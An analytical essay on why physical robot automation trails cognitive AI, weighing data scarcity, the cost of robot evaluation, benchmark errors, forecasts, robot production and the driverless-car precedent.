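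AMP1 could work without movement data partly because ordinary software turned the model's waypoints into joint movements. Goldberg calls such methods "good old-fashioned engineering." The remaining work was mostly deciding where to grip and what to do next, and the web evidently contains enough knowledge for that.

Physical Intelligence was therefore too pessimistic about what models can learn from text and images. Its argument is stronger for tasks that involve delicate contact. No simple formula predicts how a plug will catch on the rim of a socket or how a sock will bunch up, and simulators get these things wrong for the same reasons. Neither engineering nor the web can easily replace recordings of such tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, working without demonstrations, did worst on them.

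### What video leaves out

Even a vast amount of video may be the wrong data for tasks that require dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks criticizes companies such as Tesla and Figure for trying to teach humanoids with videos of people at work. He objects that video contains no touch or force, and that human dexterity depends on both.

He cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she dropped matches, fumbled to turn one around and needed about four times as long. Each fingertip normally has about 1,000 receptors that respond to pressure, and some of them detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also supply information about force.

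Brooks also points to the history of speech and image recognition. AI learned both from enormous datasets, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures without losing what people need to understand them. Telephone companies, for example, had to find out which parts of a voice they could discard. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch. Brooks concludes that visual data alone can't be enough, and he expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

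The match experiment doesn't quite support so strong a conclusion. Losing feeling in her fingertips made the woman slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. However, she had learned the skill before losing that feeling, and she could still feel the rest of her hand.

Later results also count against the claim that video can't teach dexterity. Video of people made NVIDIA's robot much better at separating cards and unscrewing caps, even though the robot used only cameras and the positions of its own joints. Those tasks depend on contact, so Brooks would presumably have expected video to help little. Physical Intelligence's robots likewise learned to use a key without sensing force.

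However, none of these systems learned from video alone. NVIDIA's also needed robot demonstrations of each task. Kareer and colleagues did not try to work out from their video when the robot should open or close its gripper, because it is hard to tell how far open a hand is while it is holding something. Their policy learned from video where to move and which object to take, but it learned how to grip from robot data only.

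Researchers have begun to supply the missing touch data. Brooks praises an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove, so that the robot's fingers copy the person's while the robot's sensors record touch. *Ego2Real* (2026) describes a way to learn two-handed tasks from first-person demonstrations that include touch, and *Ego2Contact* (2026) describes a way to predict touch from first-person video. If such predictions prove accurate, the millions of hours of existing video may contain more information about touch than Brooks assumed.

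Recordings of touch aren't yet among the main kinds of data on Jang's list. Scarce data is therefore the most plausible explanation for the gap in delicate work such as inserting plugs and tying bags, which probably needs the most data and has the least of the right kind.

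## Does the difficulty of evaluating robots explain the gap?

Besides data, developers need a way to tell whether each change to a policy improved it. Testing a change is quick for a model that writes code and slow for a robot that plugs in cables. Poor evaluation might slow robots' progress, because developers can't tell good ideas from bad ones and robots get little feedback to learn from. It might also make robots' scores inaccurate, so they could be further ahead or further behind than they appear.

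### The cost of one more attempt

A program can compare a language model's numerical answer to a math problem with the correct answer in a fraction of a second. A program can also run the model's code against a set of tests. Developers can run thousands of copies of the model at once, so they can score millions of attempts.

A robot has to make each attempt in real time. If putting a cup on a shelf takes a minute, one robot would need almost two years of nonstop work to make a million attempts. Someone usually has to put the cup back after each attempt and clean up if it broke. A person often has to judge the result too, for example whether a shirt is neatly folded.

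These costs limit what researchers can test. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a contest at Meta for robots that fetch household objects. About 60 teams submitted software, but the organizers tested only three entries on a real robot.

Simulators avoid most of this work because they reset automatically and track every object's position. Practice in a simulator more than tripled the success rate of Apple's AMP1 on RoboDojo. Bagherieh and colleagues ran the practice five times for each of the 42 tasks, with up to 48 attempts each time, and kept the best run. AMP1's successful attempts on a real arm took 280 seconds on average. At that rate, the maximum of 10,080 practice attempts would take one arm about a month of continuous operation.

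### How many trials are enough?

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its measured success rate is 90%, but the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The table shows how this range (a 95% confidence interval) narrows as the number of trials grows.

| Trials | Successes | Range for the true success rate | Robot time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 20 minutes |
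| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 50 minutes |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 16 hours 40 minutes |

Apple's real-world tests used nine trials per task. AMP1 succeeded in all nine on ten of the 12 tasks, but nine out of nine is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%. Across all 12 tasks, it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, which gives a narrower range of roughly 91% to 99% for its overall success rate on this set of tasks.

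Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A robot that fails exactly that often has a 0.999^*n* chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000.

The company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At one minute each, these take 50 hours of robot time, plus resets. If the robot fails once, the company needs about 4,700 trials. After changing the policy significantly, the company has to start again, because the earlier trials were run on the old policy.

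Developers also need many trials to compare two policies. If a change raises the true success rate from 50% to 60%, they need about 390 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 20 trials of each, they have that chance only if the change raises the rate from 50% to about 90%. Most single ideas presumably help much less, so a laboratory that runs small tests will often drop a good idea or keep a useless one.

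The same arithmetic applies to a coding model, but another thousand trials of a coding model might take minutes.

### What careful testing involves

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, shows how much work a reliable comparison takes. It compared broadly trained policies with single-task policies over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials.

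The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing. They tried every policy on one arrangement of objects, in random order, before moving on to the next, so a change in the lighting was unlikely to favor one policy. To put the objects back in the same places, they laid the live camera picture over an image of the intended scene and moved them until the two matched.

They scored each trial by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the trials, and in 2.3% of those they disagreed with the first scorers about whether the robot had succeeded. A follow-up from the same institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), lists five people who worked on the quality of the evaluations and three more who ran evaluations and collected data.

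The Toyota team ran 50 trials of each policy on each real task, which is more than robotics papers usually report. Even so, the difference in success rates was statistically significant on only two of five complex new tasks. When the team gave partial credit, the difference was significant on four, because partial credit distinguishes a robot that nearly finished from one that did nothing. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

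The team did not measure how much a policy's performance depends on luck during training. After the tests, it also discovered that its code had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have been too expensive, so the team checked the bug's effect in a smaller simulated experiment and found that it made little difference under normal conditions. People who test coding models can usually afford to run a test again, so they rarely have to leave a known mistake in their main results.

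### A shared test and its problems

Most laboratories test their own robots on their own tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by sharing the work among seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any task and scene, then runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores each policy's progress and picks the better one. Software combines these choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of games. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments of this kind because they require fewer expensive trials.

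To check the ranking's accuracy, Atreya and colleagues also had evaluators run the other five policies after each of 612 comparisons, for 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking based on pairs matched these full results better than a conventional test did. That test used 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, which was too narrow for policies meant to work anywhere. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

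RoboArena depended on honest evaluators, and the researchers acknowledged they had not tested it against people trying to cheat. In June 2026, Pertsch reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the organizers had found evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the rankings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to compare policies often did not complete their assigned comparisons. RoboArena now marks policies that have had few trials.

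In the standings described there, several world-action models, including DreamZero, were near the top. Spirit, a vision-language-action model from a Chinese startup, was competing for first place, but it had been tested in few trials. No policy led all three of the leaderboards compared, and older ones such as π0.5 still performed surprisingly well.

A ranking also shows only which policies are better than others, not how good any of them is. If every policy doubled its success rate, the order might not change. RoboArena can therefore help developers choose between policies, but its ranking can't show whether robots are catching up with cognitive AI.

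Simulation could make such comparisons less laborious. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its RoboLab benchmark correlate strongly with those on RoboArena. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, 2026) recreates real scenes in simulation and has people judge which policy did better, so nobody has to reset objects or supervise a robot. But even if simulated and real tests rank policies in the same order, the success rates may differ. The Toyota team found two simple tasks on which its policies did better in reality than in simulation. For one of them, turning a mug upright, this was probably because the simulator stopped the attempt too early.

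### Does poor evaluation slow robots down?

The history of grasping suggests that robots learn faster when feedback is easy to get. A robot picking objects out of a bin can detect whether it is holding something, then drop the object back in and try again. Google's robots had used this feedback to learn to pick up unfamiliar objects by 2018, years before robots could do most other kinds of handling. But lifting an object is one of the simplest kinds of handling, so feedback may not be the main reason robots learned it earlier.

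Robots struggle with some tasks that are easy to evaluate. When a robot screws in a light bulb, a cheap light sensor could check whether the bulb lights up. The robot can reset the task by unscrewing the bulb, which Gemini Robotics 2 nearly always managed, but it usually failed to screw one in. A computer can likewise detect whether a plug is connected, but GPT-6 Astra never managed to insert one. If checking results were the main obstacle, robots should be relatively good at these tasks. However, a check helps a robot learn only if developers use it for practice, and each attempt would still take real time.

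Cognitive AI has also advanced in work that is hard to check. The Remote Labor Index relies on people to judge the results, and its scores still rose steeply in about a year. No program can reliably tell whether a legal draft is usable, but about half of the language models' answers to legal tasks in the O\*NET sample were usable.

The lack of quick feedback on hard-to-check work may still slow AI down in both fields, but it has not stopped progress in either. Narayanan notes that AI can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which ones are good, as it can with chess moves.

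This objection convincingly counters the idea that AI needs automatic checks to improve, but it doesn't address the other difficulties of testing robots. A model can write a legal draft in a minute, ten lawyers can read the same draft, and nothing has to be reset before the next attempt. Slow attempts and resets therefore probably hold robots back more than the lack of automatic checks does. They also make robot data scarce, since an hour of robot time provides few tests and few training examples. To that extent, the difficulty of evaluating robots and the shortage of robot data are the same problem.

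### Flattering videos and missing numbers

A video can make a poor policy look good because the company can publish a successful take and leave out the failures. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 takes.

Cuts make this even easier. Newman mentions one impressive video with a suspicious number of cuts. Suppose a job has five steps and the robot gets each one right half the time. It would complete the whole job in one take out of 32, on average. If the company films each step separately and joins the successes, it needs about ten short takes.

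Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. Rivière and Denain reviewed a video in which a robot from SkildAI put earphones into their case. The video was sped up by varying amounts, so they could tell only that the robot seemed at least three times slower than a person. They also warn that many demonstrations appear to rely on frequent resets and a narrow choice of objects.

A long video without cuts is much better evidence. In one, Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour, so viewers could count many attempts and see the robot sometimes struggle and then recover. Public contests help for the same reason. Newman cites the World Humanoid Robot Games, where he saw some impressive feats and many spectacular failures, though the events he watched left out many of the skills a general-purpose robot would need.

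A success rate can also mislead when the number of trials is missing. Google DeepMind gave no trial count for the 96% that its humanoid achieved on Mercedes-Benz production lines. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true rate could be from about 80%, which would be useless on a production line, to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be only 95% to 97%.

Even a precise success rate depends heavily on the difficulty of the test. The Toyota team aimed for tasks on which its policies would succeed about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. It therefore told readers to pay more attention to the comparisons than to the rates themselves. If researchers keep making their tests harder, success rates can stay at 50% for years while robots get much better.

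### When the checker is wrong

Automatic checkers can make robots look worse than they are. Apple's review of 173 failures on RoboLab-120 attributed 121 to the benchmark. In 44 of these, the checker rejected a result that satisfied the instruction. In the other 77, the object didn't suit the gripper, which is arguably a real limitation of the robot.

One task was to put some cartons on a closed box. AMP1 put them on top in all ten attempts, but every attempt was marked as a failure because the checker tested whether the cartons were inside the box. In another task, AMP1 placed a banana on a plate of bagels, and the checker rejected it because the banana was touching the bagels instead of the plate. A third checker rejected a pasta tool nine times when it was standing in the correct holder and accepted it once, when the gripper was still holding it.

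Counting the 44 rejected results as successes would raise AMP1's success rate from 85.6% to 89.3%. This is probably an upper limit on the correction, because the researchers reviewed only the failures and would have missed any bad results the checker accepted. They also reviewed only their own system, so other entries on the leaderboard may need a similar correction.

As robots improve, checker errors make up a larger share of their recorded failures. RoboLab's checker wrongly rejected about 4% of AMP1's good results, and these rejections made up a quarter of AMP1's recorded failures. If it rejected the same share of π0.5's good results, those rejections would make up less than 2% of π0.5's recorded failures, because π0.5 failed much more often.

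Benchmarks can also favor specialized policies over generalist models. For example, LIBERO-PRO's instructions don't specify how far a drawer must open or which side of the stove is the front. Bagherieh and colleagues found that AMP1 often interpreted such instructions as a person might and still failed. A policy trained on demonstrations that passed the benchmark's checker can learn these unstated rules.

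These errors are too small to account for the gap. A correction of four percentage points matters on a test that AMP1 nearly always passes, but it would not make Gemini Robotics 2 reliable at tying trash bags. Companies also have a strong incentive to find any ability that the tests miss, since they could sell it. Videos and undisclosed trial counts mostly make robots seem closer to cognitive AI than they are.

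### Will generalist models make testing easier?

Jang expects robot evaluation to improve now that generalist models can control robots without special training. Outsiders such as Robocurve can run robot tests on the same models that others test on mathematics or coding. He thinks robotics will adopt good habits from language-model leaderboards, such as showing how performance changes when a model has more time to reason.

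He also expects researchers to rely more on measurements that need no robot. They can set aside recordings of people or robots at work and measure how well a policy predicts the movements in them. In NVIDIA's experiments with egocentric video, the prediction error fell steadily as robots' scores on real tasks rose, so it may be a useful guide to progress. But because the policy is predicting somebody else's movements, the error doesn't show whether the robot can recover from its own mistakes.

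Testing a generalist model can also be expensive. In simulation, one attempt at a RoboLab task costs an average of $1.39 with AMP1 and Opus 5.5, or about $1,700 for a full set of 1,200 attempts. With NVIDIA's Astranomy and GPT-6 Astra, an attempt costs $36.40, or almost $44,000 for the full set. On real arms, slow reasoning and damaged equipment add to the cost.

Jang is probably right that more outsiders will test the same models, which should make the results easier to compare and harder to exaggerate. Much of this testing will presumably happen in simulation, where attempts are easiest to repeat. Simulation should work well for testing how robots move rigid objects around a table, but it will help less with plugs, bags and clothing, which simulators reproduce poorly.

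## How long will physical automation trail cognitive automation?

How long the lag lasts depends on what is holding robots back. If the obstacle is data or slow testing, a large enough fleet of robots could remove much of it within a few years. If it is something the brain does that nobody has worked out, no one can predict when the lag will end. Even once robots are capable enough, companies still have to build and deploy them, which has taken well over a decade for driverless cars.

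### If the brain has better algorithms

If Erdil is right that evolution gave the brain better algorithms for perception and movement than AI has, the lag would last until somebody found algorithms about as good. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. For example, by 1960 researchers had settled on the kind of artificial neuron that today's networks use, but neural networks did not overtake other methods of labeling images until 2012.

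Developers may not need the brain's algorithms, though. Erdil expects AI to automate a task sooner if it can train on much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Language models already make up for inefficient learning by training on that much data. Inferior algorithms would therefore hold robots back mainly on tasks where developers can't collect enough data.

Looking for better algorithms is also cognitive work, and Erdil expects AI to automate the reasoning parts of AI research fairly early. If AI systems could find the missing algorithms, the lag might end soon after they became good enough to look for them. The evolutionary explanation therefore doesn't necessarily imply the longest lag, even though it makes manipulation sound hardest.

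### If robots lack data

The data explanation is easier to convert into an estimate in years. One person would need 790 million hours to read a large language model's training text. With that as the target, the table shows how long a fleet of robots would need to record the same number of hours if every robot worked 20 hours a day, every day.

| Robots | Hours recorded per year | Years to reach 790 million hours |
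|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.3 million | 108 |
| 10,000 | 73 million | 11 |
| 100,000 | 730 million | 1.1 |

A company could start with 10,000 robots and reach the target in about three and a half years by doubling its fleet every year.

Until the robots could work alone, people would have to steer them. Running 100,000 robots for 20 hours a day would take about 350,000 full-time operators. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 790 million hours would cost about $16 billion. The largest technology companies could afford that, but most robotics companies could not.

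Robots doing paid work would be a much cheaper source of data, but customers pay only for fairly capable robots. Most of those robots would record the same task repeatedly, as Ambi Robotics' package sorters do.

The target may also be much too high. Understanding AI (2026) reports that in August Generalist AI announced a model that could do a new task after one human demonstration, and that Skild AI soon said the same of its model, for tasks of up to ten minutes. If this works for most tasks, robots may need far less data than language models did. But delicate work could take longer to automate than the table suggests, because it probably also requires recordings of touch.

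### If testing is too slow

Slow testing sets a minimum time for each improvement, but a larger fleet of robots can shorten it. If a job takes an hour, one robot working 20 hours a day would take 150 days to complete the roughly 3,000 flawless trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A hundred robots would take a day and a half.

Some faults appear only after long use, and using more robots doesn't make them appear sooner. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots for warehouses, found that a few had begun to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps it was loose enough that crouching disconnected a cable. According to Understanding AI, the fault appeared only in robots that had been in use for a while.

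Companies also have to make many improvements one after another, because each test shows them what to change next. If every new version needs a week of trials, a company can try about 50 versions a year. So if testing explains the lag, the lag should shrink as fleets grow but not disappear. Testing adds weeks or months to each new version, which alone is no reason to expect a lag of decades.

### If generalist models are enough

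If generalist models can control robots well, each new one should improve office work and robots together, and the lag in ability should almost vanish. For rigid objects on a table, the main remaining obstacle is delay. An average successful attempt by Apple's AMP1 took 280 seconds, including 211 in which the arm waited for the model. With reasoning ten times as fast, the attempt would take

69 + 21 = 90 seconds.

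Another tenfold improvement would save only about 19 seconds more, because the arm would still have to move for 69.

AI models can get cheaper without responding faster. A company can cut its price by serving more users at once on the same chips, which doesn't speed up any one user's answer and may slow it down. Developers may also spend the savings on having the model reason for longer, since this makes the robot succeed more often. Forecasts of when generalist models will be fast enough for robots should therefore be based on how long a decision takes rather than its price.

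Some robotics companies are already counting on general-purpose AI companies to handle long plans. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot developers should leave those plans to such companies and concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes. If he is right, robots will get much of their ability to do long jobs from progress in cognitive AI, with little delay. Understanding AI doubts that long plans can be separated so neatly from short tasks, because people often change their plan after learning something from a small step, as when a plumber finds a rusted pipe behind the wall and has to rethink the whole job.

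### Can AI speed up robotics research?

AI can also help to invent better robots, though it will probably speed up robotics less than research on cognitive AI. Coding agents can write training software, build simulations and look for patterns in failures, but somebody still has to run trials on real machines. If trials take up a share *s* of a project and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, the project as a whole becomes

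1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

times as fast. Suppose *k* is 10. A robotics project that spends 40% of its time on trials would go about 2.2 times as fast. A software project that spends 10% of its time waiting for experiments would go about 5.3 times as fast.

With these invented figures, the lag would shrink at first and then grow. This assumes that the lag is six years now and that, without AI's help, robots would improve at the pace cognitive AI once did. At 2.2 times that pace, they would need about 2.8 years to match the progress cognitive AI made in the past six, so the lag would fall to 2.8 years. After that, robots would have to match progress that AI had already sped up 5.3-fold, and the lag would grow by about seven months every year.

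The lag would stop growing if robotics companies reduced the share of time they spend on trials, by using more robots or moving more work into simulation. Simulation helps least with plugs, bags and cloth, so robots might keep up with cognitive AI on rigid objects while falling further behind on everything else.

Brooks doubts that AI will shorten these cycles. When a reader of his essay suggested that generative AI was compressing them, he replied that people always think their own time is different. For laboratory work, this seems too pessimistic. In 2026, generalist models went from rarely to usually succeeding at tabletop tasks within four months, far less than ten to twenty years. Brooks has a stronger case about deploying robots in workplaces.

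### Which jobs come first?

In December 2024 Erdil used his version of Moravec's argument to predict which work AI would automate earlier and which later. The earlier group consisted of

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that doesn't depend on movement, such as novels, music and digital images
- the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.

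He expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them, partly for legal and social reasons. The later group consisted of jobs that require dexterity, such as car mechanic, plumber and surgeon. He left some in-person jobs out of that group, such as teacher and pharmacist, because they don't require especially complex motor skills.

Two years later, the two ends of his list look about right. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, and it can finish some software tasks that take a person about a week. On the physical side, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) rated American job tasks by how well existing robots can perform them. It found that robots can do little of a general repairer's work, even in highly controlled environments.

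The same index places driving among the jobs most exposed to robots, along with warehouse work. This is evidence against Erdil's broader claim that any job with high demands on perception and movement will be hard to automate, since driving makes such demands. A driver needs good perception but handles very little, which is more evidence that manipulation is the difficult part.

Anthropic also found highly interpersonal tasks among the least exposed work. Erdil's argument doesn't obviously predict this, but Moravec put social interaction among the abilities that computers would acquire last.

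Plumbing and engine repair require skilled hands, but Newman uses them as examples of jobs that also demand planning on a larger scale, and replanning whenever a bolt sticks. Robots will also need to know things that nobody has written down, such as where a household keeps its supplies or whether a nursing home resident's uneven gait is normal for them. To the extent that robots can't replace plumbers because they lack this knowledge and planning ability, progress in cognitive AI will shorten the lag.

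According to Anthropic's overall figures, robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. The figures count any autonomous machine that senses and acts as a robot, so the three-quarters combines what many different machines can do. A single machine that could do three-quarters of this work in ordinary workplaces would be a far greater achievement. The figures therefore don't show that the lag is nearly over.

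By Anthropic's estimate, the amount of physical work that is still beyond robots has shrunk by about 2% a year. At that rate, halving the remaining quarter would take 34 years. But the estimate covers about 50 years, nearly all of them before robots could learn from large datasets or use generalist models.

### Forecasts that measure different things

Forecasters disagree by decades about robots' progress, partly because they have different achievements in mind. Jang predicted in April 2026 that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, with a dozen or more companies soon following. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* gives more specific dates.

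The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts in April and May on when AI would outperform nearly all professionals at their work, with physical work deliberately excluded.

| What is supposed to happen | Forecast | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First general-purpose home robots on sale | October 2027 | Jang |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more | 2030 | Median expert |
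| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, he hopes by 2040 | Brooks |
| Expensive robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2030 | Brooks |
| Affordable version of that robot | Not before 2035 | Brooks |
| AI outperforms top professionals at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation | 2050 | Median expert |

The first and last rows date very different levels of ability, so the 23 years between them don't show that physical automation will come before cognitive automation. Jang's date is for robots with limited abilities, which he expects to move things around the house, fold laundry, perform a few party tricks and interest a few thousand enthusiasts. The experts' date is for AI that beats 90% of the people in every desk job at no more than five times the cost. It is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing that such AI existed before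 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

The experts' dates for cognitive AI also look too late. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with an 80% success rate. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If cognitive AI arrives much sooner than they expect and robots don't, the lag will be longer than their answers imply.

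Jang and Brooks disagree less about 2027 than it seems. Brooks accepts that robots' dexterity may improve markedly over the next decade and still be pathetic by human standards, and Jang doesn't think the first home robots will replace anyone. They disagree more about what happens next. Jang expects robots to develop as language models did, perhaps within 12 to 24 months. He thinks factories and other businesses will buy robots in large numbers once they are very useful. Brooks considers such rapid adoption implausible, and he singles out the head of a humanoid company who promised robots in 10% of American households by 2030.

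Brooks has been good at resisting hype, but in most of his dated forecasts he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year, so no delay can prove him wrong. He also judges success strictly. In mid-2026 he wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot getting around a typical home, because the homes in demonstrations are like movie sets, with wide, clear walkways. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had by then controlled robots in unfamiliar homes, but they were on wheels and couldn't have managed the steps that Brooks includes in his definition.

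Understanding AI expects humanoids to need many years, and perhaps decades, to overcome their remaining problems, which include dexterity, long tasks, unfamiliar situations, cost and safety. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for only 5 to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. Legged robots also fall over when they lose power. 1X, which plans to put humanoids in homes by the end of 2026, won't accept families with young children into its test program.

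After Physical Intelligence's quick success with the first household challenges, Benjie Holson published a harder set in January 2026, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them. Perhaps few companies tried, but progress did not continue at the pace seen on the first set.

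The overheating and falling have little to do with intelligence. A wheeled base avoids the falls and a better motor runs cooler, so these problems may delay humanoids more than other robots.

### Building enough robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. It calculates that the world's supply of parts would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that slow a motor's rotation to produce the force needed to move a joint. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40.

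Production would have to double about five times to get from 16,000 to 500,000, which would take two and a half years at the current pace. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier. That is a doubling about every five months, which suggests that the pace has held up.

Other counts for the same six months differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one research firm that counted 19,100 shipments worldwide and another that counted more than 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The highest figure is about twice the lowest, but when production doubles every six months, that difference shifts the date it reaches the ceiling by only about six months.

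Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend. Humanoid production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Demand from these buyers could disappear long before production reaches 500,000.

The ceiling assumes that every suitable reducer goes into a humanoid, which won't happen, but it is also rising as manufacturers expand. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Much of 2028 would go into building factories, which takes at best six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

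These numbers are small compared with the workforce. One forecaster in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page of employment forecasts, writes that "if you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does roughly one person's job. Replacing seven million workers would take 14 years at 500,000 robots a year, or a little over two years at 3 million.

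The calculation assumes humanoids, but many jobs don't require them. A robot with two arms on a wheeled base needs no reducers for legs, so the same supply of parts would build more robots. Denain and Rivière also leave out robots that help build robots, and advanced AI that directs the expansion. Both would speed up production, although robots couldn't help much until companies had built many capable ones.

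Price may hold robots back longer than production does. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Language models have no comparable problem, since office workers can already use them over the internet on the computers they have.

The lag will probably be shorter than forty years, because prices can fall much faster than the historical trend. Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, with the cheapest at about $1,600. A more general robot would also spread its cost over many tasks, unlike a single-task machine.

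Cheaper robots aren't enough by themselves. Understanding AI notes that the purchase price has usually been well under half the cost of putting a robot to work, with the rest going to things like setup and training. In May its reporter watched a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse take about 40 seconds to move each box to a chute. The company had to train it for every new product, which took only five minutes each time. Robots that could handle unfamiliar objects would save much of this work, so progress in AI may cut the cost of using robots more than the cost of making them.

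### How long driverless cars took

Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from demonstration to service. By 1987, a car had driven itself on a freeway near Munich. Brooks rode in a predecessor of today's Waymo cars in 2012. In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driver's license. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

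None of this happened on time. By September 2026, Waymo was operating in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October, it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

Waymo's driverless service is now large in places. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. But the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after safety incidents, and Fortune reported in November that the company had paused freeway rides across the country for a second time.

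People still do some of the work in Waymo's driverless taxi service. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. The staff couldn't keep up, and the waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Companies will probably introduce household robots in a similar way, with remote operators to help when they get stuck, so the first robots will replace less labor than they seem to.

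Growth can be fast once a service works. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips to grow from 0.27% at the end of 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. Brooks, however, thinks driverless cars won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028.

Understanding AI quotes the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins as saying that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. If they are right, and if robots take as long as self-driving cars have, robots will be about as widespread in 2037 as Waymo's cars are today, common in some places and absent from most.

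Robots could progress faster than driverless cars have. A driverless car has to be extremely safe before it can carry its first passenger, while a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. Companies can therefore start selling robots for undemanding jobs and improve them as they collect data. They also have far better AI to start from than Google had for its cars in 2015.

Robot manipulation could also progress more slowly than self-driving cars did. A car only has to drive, and other companies already knew how to build reliable cars when Google added the sensors and software. Nobody yet makes a robot hand as capable and durable as a human one, and homes vary much more than roads do.

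Cognitive AI could also take a long time to spread through the economy, even where it needs no new machines. Narayanan points out that electricity took 40 years to replace steam power in factories because the supporting infrastructure wasn't there. Brooks estimates that even software typically needs 20 years or more to reach large-scale use. If offices are slow to adopt AI that can already do their work, robots will have time to catch up, and physical automation may trail cognitive automation by fewer years in practice than in the laboratory.
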